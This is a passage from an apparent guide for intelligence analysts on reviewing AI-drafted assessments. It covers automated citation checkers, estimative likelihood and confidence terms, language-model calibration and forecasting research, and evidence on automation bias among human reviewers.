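- every claim that would be surprising or important if true but has only one source

The reviewer can sample the rest. If 15 of the 40 citations support key judgments or fall into the other groups, the reviewer could check those 15 and a random 10 of the other 25, which would take two and a half hours. An agency without that time should cut the number of claims rather than check a small share of a long draft and describe the whole as verified.

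### Automated citation checkers

Software can check every citation in a draft within minutes, so it avoids the main weakness of sampling, but its reliability depends on what it checks.

Checking whether a link works is the easiest task, but it does not show whether the page supports the claim. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and looks for archived copies. The models then replaced the addresses that failed, which cut the share of dead links in their answers from 5–16 percent to below 1 percent. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, mostly because of paywalls and websites that block automated visitors. A weaker model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

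Other tools check whether a publication exists. The Decoder reports that CiteAudit, which compares references with databases and web searches, is 97.2 percent accurate. According to Rao and colleagues, that figure is for artificial examples, and accuracy falls to 90 percent on real ones. General-purpose models can be much worse. The Decoder reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of all genuine citations as false. At that rate, a reviewer checking a draft with 40 genuine citations would have to look up almost 20 of them unnecessarily, and might start ignoring the warnings.

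Even a good checker wrongly flags some references. In a large audit of biomedical papers, the automated system had a precision of 91 percent, so about 9 of every 100 references it flagged were not at fault, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. A person should confirm the result before an agency deletes a source or blames an analyst.

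Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder, but recent models do it fairly well when given the full text and a narrow question. Zyskind had models check the papers they had cited, one at a time and separately from their original answers. On purpose-built questions, they missed 18 of 138 wrong claims (13 percent) and wrongly rejected 15 of 245 correct ones (6 percent). On the questions from newly accepted papers, they rejected 31 of the 34 exaggerated claims. Models can often detect exaggerations in their own writing when asked about them directly.

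At those rates, a checker would find three or four of the four bad citations in a draft of 40 and raise about two false alarms, while checking a random sample of 10 citations would find one bad citation on average. If the checker's mistakes were independent of each other, it would still miss at least one bad citation in about 43 percent of such drafts. The results come from scientific papers, and no comparable test covers intelligence reports. The automated judge that Hirsch and colleagues used for a more detailed classification agreed with human labels on only 76 percent of 50 sentences.

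These tools also can't check a citation if they can't access its source. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested automatic checks of legal citations and found that models were improving but could not reach some of the material they needed. A checker outside an agency's secure network would have the same trouble with a classified report. It should mark such a citation as unchecked, because a reviewer could easily mistake a blank result for a pass.

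Analysts can make automatic checking easier by asking the model for a table with one row per claim, giving the source, the page and the exact words that support the claim. A simple text search can then check each quotation. When Al Kalbani and colleagues did this, every quotation from two of their three tools appeared word for word in the cited article. The third tool altered 7 of its 101 quotations, and 52 of the 94 it copied correctly were not on the page it gave. But an exact quotation does not show that the source is important. Of the articles that mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing, the same three tools classified 40 to 79 percent as substantial discussions of it.

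The best arrangement at present is to run a checker on the whole draft and have a person check everything it flags, as well as the claims behind the key judgments even if the checker passes them. A checker that examines one citation at a time will not detect that three sources share an origin or that the draft omits a fourth source. A model can help with both problems if the reviewer asks it to group sources by origin or search for evidence against the main judgment. It may still miss a source, as the tools in the Spanish plume test did, so the reviewer should also ask someone who knows the subject what the draft has left out.

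## Checking words of likelihood and confidence

A draft can pass every source check and still mislead the reader about how likely something is. A reviewer can trace citations back to the original reports, but "likely" and "high confidence" express someone's conclusions from those reports, so there is no page to compare them with.

From a one-line request, a language model can produce a sentence such as "We assess with high confidence that an attack is likely," which sounds like the work of an intelligence service.

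| Phrase | Work the reader will assume someone did | What the model may have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| "We" | Analysts discussed the judgment and their service stands behind it | Used the plural because published assessments do |
| "assess" | Someone weighed the reports, including those that disagree | Summarised the reports, or answered without any |
| "with high confidence" | Someone examined how good the sources are and how sound the reasoning is | Added a phrase that often accompanies firm statements |
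| "an attack" | The authors agreed on what would count as an attack, where and by when | Repeated a vague word from the request |
| "is likely" | Someone estimated the probability and chose the term that covers it | Chosen a word that suits the tone of the paragraph |

Together these phrases make the sentence sound authoritative, but they don't show that it is right. It may still be right, because current models can compare reports and produce a sensible probability. However, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's knowledge.

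### Likelihood and analytic confidence

The invented sentence also breaks an ODNI rule that bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. Someone who reads "high confidence" and "likely" together could easily think the attack is 90 percent certain, when the analysts meant a 70 percent chance, judged on good evidence.

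Likelihood is the probability of an event. Analytic confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support that probability. We can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst might put the chance of a naval exercise off Port Selin at 75 percent but have low confidence in that number, because it depends on one official's remark about pilots' leave and a dredging notice could cut it to 20 percent.

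The difference affects what the reader should do. If confidence is low, the food ministry may want to phone the dredging company before it redirects its ships. If confidence is high, another call is unlikely to change much.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) bases the rating on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Analysts then add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

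### Sherman Kent's problem

In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate said that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent replied that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds (Kent, 1964, *Words of Estimative Probability*).

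Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance to an 80 percent chance. This troubled him more than the reader's mistake, because the board had agreed on a phrase without agreeing on how likely the event was.

With a colleague, Max Foster, he tried to attach odds to 11 common phrases. They gave up because intelligence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions. Their next attempt started from the numbers and had only five ranges:

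- almost certain: 93 percent, give or take about 6
- probable: 75 percent, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50 percent, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30 percent, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7 percent, give or take about 5

Kent wanted writers to use "possible" only for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to add an adjective to it. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that artificial definitions gave language a false precision. They also said many readers would ignore the definitions, which he admitted. He soon gave up on an agreed vocabulary and on printing the table in every estimate.

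### The American and British scales

Both countries later adopted fixed scales. Defence Intelligence, part of the British defence ministry, developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and British analysts now use an updated version of it. The American scale is in ICD 203.

| ICD 203 terms | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
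| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

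The scales can word the same estimate quite differently. An event with a 42 percent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Kent would have rejected the second phrase. A model has learned from documents that use each scale, so a draft may mix them. A text search for every likelihood term will find those not on the agency's own list. The search should also include "may", "might" and "could", which suggest a judgment without stating it.

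A correctly chosen term can still be too broad for the decision. Suppose a detour costs the ministry $200,000 and arriving at a closed port costs $300,000. The detour pays only if the chance of closure is above two-thirds, but "likely" includes probabilities above and below that. PHIA prefers words to exact percentages because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent can look too precise. That concern is fair, but an analyst who knows the reader's threshold can at least say whether the estimate is above or below it.

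### What readers take the words to mean

An early CIA survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Later research fits this fairly well. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises work by Mosteller and Youtz, who combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. Different groups of people gave similar average values for most of them. The main exception was "possible", which some people placed near zero and others near 50 percent. Averages also hide differences between individuals, which matter because an assessment may be written mainly for one reader.

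According to the same summary, Wintle and colleagues found that readers' interpretations matched official guidelines less well for negative terms such as "unlikely". "The port will probably stay open" may therefore be safer than "the port is unlikely to close".

Printing numerical ranges beside words of likelihood seems to help readers understand them as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested statements from the UN's climate panel on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. When the statements included numerical ranges as well as words, their interpretations were closer to the official definitions. Officials who read assessments every week may do better than the public, but adding "(55–80 percent)" to a key judgment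 takes almost no effort.

### How models use the words

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to assign probabilities to 17 expressions and compared the results with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of the expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the human one, though the two matched on "almost certain" and "about even". GPT-4's value for "we doubt" moved by 40 points when the researchers switched the request from English to Chinese.

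Newer models are closer to human usage. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions of likelihood. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but assigned most of them somewhat higher probabilities. For "possible", the models' average was about 51 percent, compared with 37 percent for people. When a model writes "unlikely", a reader may therefore assume a lower chance than the model would give as a number.

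The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the model to turn the word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. Some small models missed by about 27 points, worse than if they had answered 50 every time. A strong model can apply a scale fairly consistently, but an agency that runs a small model on its own secure network should test that model's consistency before relying on it.

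A model can use these words consistently and still pick the wrong one for the evidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave sets of simulated forecasts to nine models, most of them small. The models chose terms from fixed lists, one for how likely the event was and another for how certain the forecast was. They usually repeated their choices, but the terms often did not follow the order of the underlying numbers, especially for certainty. Certainty in that experiment was a statistical property, so it is simpler than analytic confidence, which also depends on who the sources are and how they know what they claim.

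A missing hedge is poor evidence that a statement is right. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions. Of the models' wrong answers, 75 percent contained no hedge. The error rate was 64 percent for hedged answers and 40 percent for unhedged ones.

The researchers also removed a key detail from each question, so that one about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of cases. They answered the rest, usually without mentioning that anything was missing, and 52 percent of those answers were wrong. A manager who asks "Is an attack likely?" without naming a place or a period risks getting the same kind of guess.

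### Calibration and forecasting

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Models' calibration depends heavily on the subject. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average 62 percent chance of resolving open mathematical conjectures it had chosen. It resolved 9 of 87, or 10 percent. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that two models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms, but that every model tested was overconfident about what would prove feasible.

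Results for football forecasts were different. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found four AI agents underconfident about the outcomes they favoured, although favourites did unusually well at that tournament. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in either direction. A reviewer therefore can't correct a model's probabilities by subtracting a fixed amount.

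Reviewers can still use the stated percentages to decide which judgments to check first. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the models picked the right result 50 percent of the time when their stated confidence was lowest and 73 percent when it was highest. Even the overconfident mathematical model tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to solve. Verbal hedges may also help reviewers choose what to check. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 80 models, found that hedges were a better guide than the percentages models stated. This is compatible with the weak result of Sadi and colleagues, since hedges can be better than stated percentages without being very good.

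On standard forecasting questions, the best AI systems now match the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer tournament of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

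Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench comparison. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but two of its objections are important. The human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their results. The AI systems may also have relied on prediction-market prices, which ForecastBench includes with many questions.

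Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the second objection. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had received. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the search and other tools of the best systems, scored 68.1 on its index with the price and 51.5 without it. Answering 50 percent every time would score 50, and repeating the price would score 70.9. The human forecasters also had the prices, so these results do not undo the finding of parity, but they show how much a forecast can depend on other people's analysis.

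There is no market price for a naval exercise off Port Selin. The best forecasting systems also do much more than a chatbot asked to draft a paper. The leading one on ForecastBench breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are only about six months behind such systems, so this difference may not last.

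Models' weakness on conditional questions, such as "If the ships divert, will bread prices rise?", matters more for policy work. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still thought the models weaker than top superforecasters. An agency with a clear question and a deadline could reasonably run a dedicated forecasting system and compare its number with the draft's, but it has less reason to trust either number when the question is about the effects of a policy.

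### Does professional wording increase trust?

The best evidence concerns the length of explanations. Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence reduced this overestimation.

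These experiments did not test intelligence vocabulary. The claim that "we assess with high confidence" makes a model's draft more persuasive is a plausible inference from related findings. Experienced officials may react differently from the public. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* found that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-enriched intelligence when non-AI sources corroborated it, which suggests that they look beyond the wording. An agency could test the effect by giving officials the same judgment with and without such phrases.

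### Checking a judgment

For each key judgment, the analyst should be able to answer four questions in writing. The answers below are for "The navy will probably hold an exercise off Port Selin between 10 and 20 March."

1. What is the evidence? A harbour official said that pilots may not take leave in that period. The navy held exercises there in two earlier years.
2. What is the main assumption? The harbour stops leave mainly for naval exercises.
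3. What is the strongest alternative? The harbour needs its pilots because of dredging.
4. What would change the judgment? A dredging contract for those dates would lower the probability, while a naval warning to shipping would raise it.

A model can fill in all four answers, so the reviewer should question the analyst about at least one of them with the draft put away. An analyst who approved the model's text without doing the work will usually struggle to explain why dredging is less likely than an exercise.

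The analyst should also ask the model the same question in different words, in a new session with the same files. If the draft gives a 70 percent chance that the navy will hold an exercise, the analyst could ask how likely it is that the navy will not hold one. The answer should be about 30 percent. If it is 50, the estimate depends on the phrasing, and the analyst should not print it.

A consistent answer is weaker evidence than it seems. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that repeated questioning measures a model's confidence in its answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. Asking another company's model helps, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared three older models, describes forecasting errors that different models share, so agreement between two models should not be treated as agreement between two independent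 analysts.

The last step is to delete phrases with no work behind them. If nobody rated the sources, "with high confidence" should go. "Likely" needs more care, because deleting it would turn a judgment into a statement of fact. The analyst has to make an estimate or state that the evidence does not allow one. After the check, the invented sentence might become:

> An armed group will probably attack the port before 20 March (55–80 percent). We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one source whose access we have not confirmed.

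This is longer and sounds less impressive, but the reader can see what to ask next.

### Scoring judgments afterwards

An office can test whether its likelihood terms are reliable by recording them and checking what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability assigned to each event, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

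Suppose an office called 20 events "very likely" and 13 of them happened. ICD 203 defines the term as a probability of 80 to 95 percent, which has a midpoint of 87.5 percent.

- Each event that happened adds (0.875 − 1)², or about 0.016.
- Each event that did not happen adds (0.875 − 0)², or about 0.766.
- The total is 13 × 0.015625 + 7 × 0.765625 = 5.5625. Divided by 20, this gives a score of 0.278.

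The office was right about 13 of the 20 events, but it would have scored better by saying 50 percent every time. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the seven wrong forecasts outweighed the 13 correct ones. If the office had called the same events "likely", with a midpoint of 67.5 percent, it would have scored 0.228. The overconfident mathematical model scored 0.351.

Twenty judgments are a small sample, so the result could be bad luck. If each event had an 87.5 percent chance and the outcomes were independent, the chance that 13 or fewer would happen is less than 1 percent. If each event had an 80 percent chance, the bottom of the range, it is about 9 percent. The office should keep counting, but it already has good reason to use "very likely" more sparingly.

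Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a score of 0.081, but an office that forecasts only easy questions could match that without any skill. A comparison of analysts and models is therefore fair only if both answer the same questions with the same information. Nobody can score a judgment that is not testable as the British standards define the term.

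Human analysts use these words loosely too, as Kent's colleagues did, but that does not mean they forecast badly. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from those that would not, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Their main fault was expressing more doubt than their record justified.

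Those results come from one country's analysts, who may have been better than most. Still, readers had reason to take "probably" seriously because the analysts' accuracy had been measured. Readers can have the same reason to trust a model's "probably" if an agency scores the model's judgments on the agency's own questions. Until then, readers should know that no one has done this scoring.

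## Why reviewers accept wrong drafts and what reduces it

The checks on sources and likelihood terms work only if the reviewer doubts the draft enough to do them. Automation bias weakens that doubt. Researchers call acting on a machine's wrong output a commission error and missing what the machine leaves out an omission error.

Suppose a draft states that the navy will close Port Selin and cites a notice that only stops pilots' leave. A reviewer who approves the sentence makes a commission error, while one who never considers dredging because the draft does not mention it makes an omission error. Omission errors are usually harder to avoid because the draft contains no wrong sentence to question.

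### Experiments in simulated cockpits

The best-known experiment on these errors, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, used 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

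The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a warning about modern cockpits. But students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, although students rarely made the omissions it caused when they worked without it.

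On average, the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 percent, when it was really 94 percent. They knew it made mistakes, but that was not enough to make them check it.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, the researchers tried four remedies: a second crew member, an instruction that students must verify the aid's directions, the word "Verify" on the screen, and training on the two types of error. None reduced omission errors. The training reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary instructions, and the other three remedies had no significant effect.

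A second person may fail to help because people often try less hard when they share a task. The second student also had a page of multiplication problems to solve, much as a manager who countersigns a paper has other papers to read.

Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" signals that had not appeared. A reviewer's honest memory of having checked a source is therefore weaker evidence than a copy of the passage.

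In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) linked complacency to workload, because people monitor an automated task less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. They found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. Skitka's result suggests that training can still reduce commission errors.

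Alberdi (2009) objects that the term "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy. The term implies that the user trusts the machine too much and needs retraining, but people can miss errors for other reasons. For example, a reviewer who checks a draft sentence by sentence may run out of time before asking what it left out. More scepticism would not help that reviewer much, but a separate search for missing evidence would.

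### Doctors given wrong advice

Trials with doctors more closely resemble the review of an assessment, because the advice can be prose written by a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

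Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group whose advice had no errors, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received error-free advice, the wrong advice lowered first-choice accuracy by nearly 29 points on the other three.

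The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made their decisions significantly less accurate than they had been without advice.

A senior reviewer is a better safeguard against wrong drafts than a junior one, but experience gives only some protection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a series of mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but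 only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent.

Specialists can also review a model's output well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of the responses from AMIE, a medical model. Cardiologists who oversaw the model usually identified its hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The cardiologists were also working in their own field, while a manager reviewing papers on ten countries is often working outside theirs.

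### Effort and self-confidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. In many offices, approving a paragraph takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a comment, finding a better source and perhaps missing the deadline. An agency could reduce this difference in effort by letting the reviewer mark a sentence "not supported" and send it back without rewriting it.

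Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more (summarised in Center for Engaged Learning, *Unlocking the Link Between Generative AI Confidence and Critical Thinking Skills*). These are self-reports, and someone who missed an error would not know to report it. The pattern still fits the difference between junior and senior radiologists, since someone who could have done the task alone has something to compare the output with.

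### Tests with analysts, cadets and the public

Few experiments have involved people who work in national security. The largest related experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants answered first, then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

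People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make staff more willing to follow its advice than no introduction would. However, the study compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Changing an answer was also often right, because the advice was sometimes correct.

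In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all these rounds, and the public in 9.0 percent. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent and 18 percent.

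The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but they did not assign anyone to either. The cadets were also better at the task, answering 77 percent correctly in the practice rounds against the public's 52 percent, although the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. The result is encouraging, but an agency should not assume that a training course would have the same effect.

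The most direct evidence about working analysts concerns images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US intelligence analysts judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated, before and after a 30-minute lesson on common faults such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows. They were better at telling the two apart after the lesson. Each analyst saw a different set of images in each round, and half saw the sets in reverse order, so easier images could not explain the improvement.

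Accuracy rose by 9 points from 72 percent, mostly because the analysts wrongly rejected fewer real photographs. Their accuracy on real photographs rose by about 14 points, although with so few analysts the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 points. Kamali and colleagues summarise earlier research on faces in which training improved detection of AI images by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real ones by 5.

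The lesson probably does not carry over directly to text, because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one, with no visible fault like a six-fingered hand in an image. The faults also change as models improve, so any such training needs regular updates.

### When people reject correct output

A reviewer can also be too suspicious. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians scored 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Physicians with access to the model therefore missed most of its potential benefit,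 either because they rejected its suggestions or because they did not ask it the right questions.

Clinicians also passed over good advice in real clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that a model had given with its most serious alerts. They judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. Partly following advice can be sensible, for example if the patient has already had a recommended test, but the experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases.

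Kahn and colleagues also reported that cadets and the public each rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret. The public's 1,592 trials are about as many as the easy rounds in which those 702 people would have received any AI advice, so the count may include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

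A reviewer could wrongly reject part of an assessment by deleting a correct warning because it came from a model, or by softening "very likely" to "likely" out of habit. These changes feel careful, and probably nobody will investigate them.

### When review makes a draft worse

Whether reviewers improve a model's work depends on how many wrong judgments they miss and how many right ones they make wrong. Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 judgments right. If reviewers keep 98 percent of those, 833 stay right and 17 become wrong.

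- If the reviewers correct 30 percent of the 150 wrong judgments, they fix 45. The total is 878, or 87.8 percent, so the review helped.
- If they correct only 10 percent, they fix 15. The total is 848, or 84.8 percent, slightly worse than the model alone.

In general, joint accuracy is p × k + (1 − p) × c, where p is the share of judgments the model gets right, k is the share of those that reviewers keep, and c is the share of wrong ones they correct. Review raises accuracy only if reviewers fix more judgments than they spoil. In this example, they must fix more than 17 of the 150 wrong judgments, or about 11 percent. The share they must fix rises quickly as models improve, even if they still keep 98 percent of the right judgments.

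| Judgments the model gets right | Wrong judgments per 1,000 | Right judgments the reviewers spoil | Share of wrong judgments they must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 150 | 17 | 11% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 98% | 20 | about 20 | 98% |

Reviewers of a very good model's drafts therefore need to be more careful about what they change. Before they overrule a judgment, they should be able to point to a source or a flaw in the reasoning, rather than just a vague feeling that it "sounds too strong".

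The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not. A reviewer who wrongly changes 17 minor judgments but stops one false report of an imminent attack has probably done more good than harm. The formula also leaves out that reviewers of assessments can mark a judgment as doubtful and ask for more evidence. Even so, an agency that doesn't know how many correct judgments its reviewers wrongly change can't tell whether review makes its papers more accurate.

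### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Some features of a draft help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones, while others make every answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant whose answers could be right or wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

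The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta. The last two columns estimate how many questions they would answer correctly if Theta were right 50 or 85 percent of the time and they behaved the same way.

| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct if Theta is right 50% of the time | Correct if Theta is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
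| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 60.4% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 69.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 67.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 71.4% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, although participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases. Adding an explanation to the sources eliminated most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

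The best display depends on how accurate the model is. Sources alone do slightly better when the model is right half the time, but sources with an explanation do better once it is right more than about 57 percent of the time. When the model is right 85 percent of the time, participants in every row would have done better by accepting Theta's answer. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own. Analysts working in their own field should make better first guesses.

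Sources also made participants more confident in their final answers, even on questions Theta got wrong. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but an analyst can't assume that theirs will be. An irrelevant link might increase confidence without helping anyone find the error.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants relied less on those. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. If an analyst has a model polish a draft before review, reviewers may lose such clues, because the model can remove the contradiction and keep the error. It is better to ask the model to list contradictions and leave the text unchanged until someone has resolved them.

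### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the draft | Unknown: in the two aircraft studies everyone answered first, so there was no comparison group | The reviewer must read the main sources first, and may cling to a wrong first answer |
| A forced pause | Unknown, but a "Verify" prompt had no significant effect on Skitka's students | Delays sound drafts as much as bad ones |
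| Displayed uncertainty | Mixed: some forms help and others do not | Useless or harmful if the stated uncertainty is wrong |
| Displayed sources | Agreement with wrong answers fell from 78 to 68 percent, and agreement with right ones rose from 67 to 73 percent | About 30 extra seconds for each wrong answer and 11 for each right one |
| Training on known failures | A third fewer commission errors among students, but no effect on omissions; 9 points more accuracy for analysts judging images | About 30 minutes for the image training, plus updates |
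| Accountability | No significant effect when researchers imposed it on pilots | Little time, but it could encourage needless caution |

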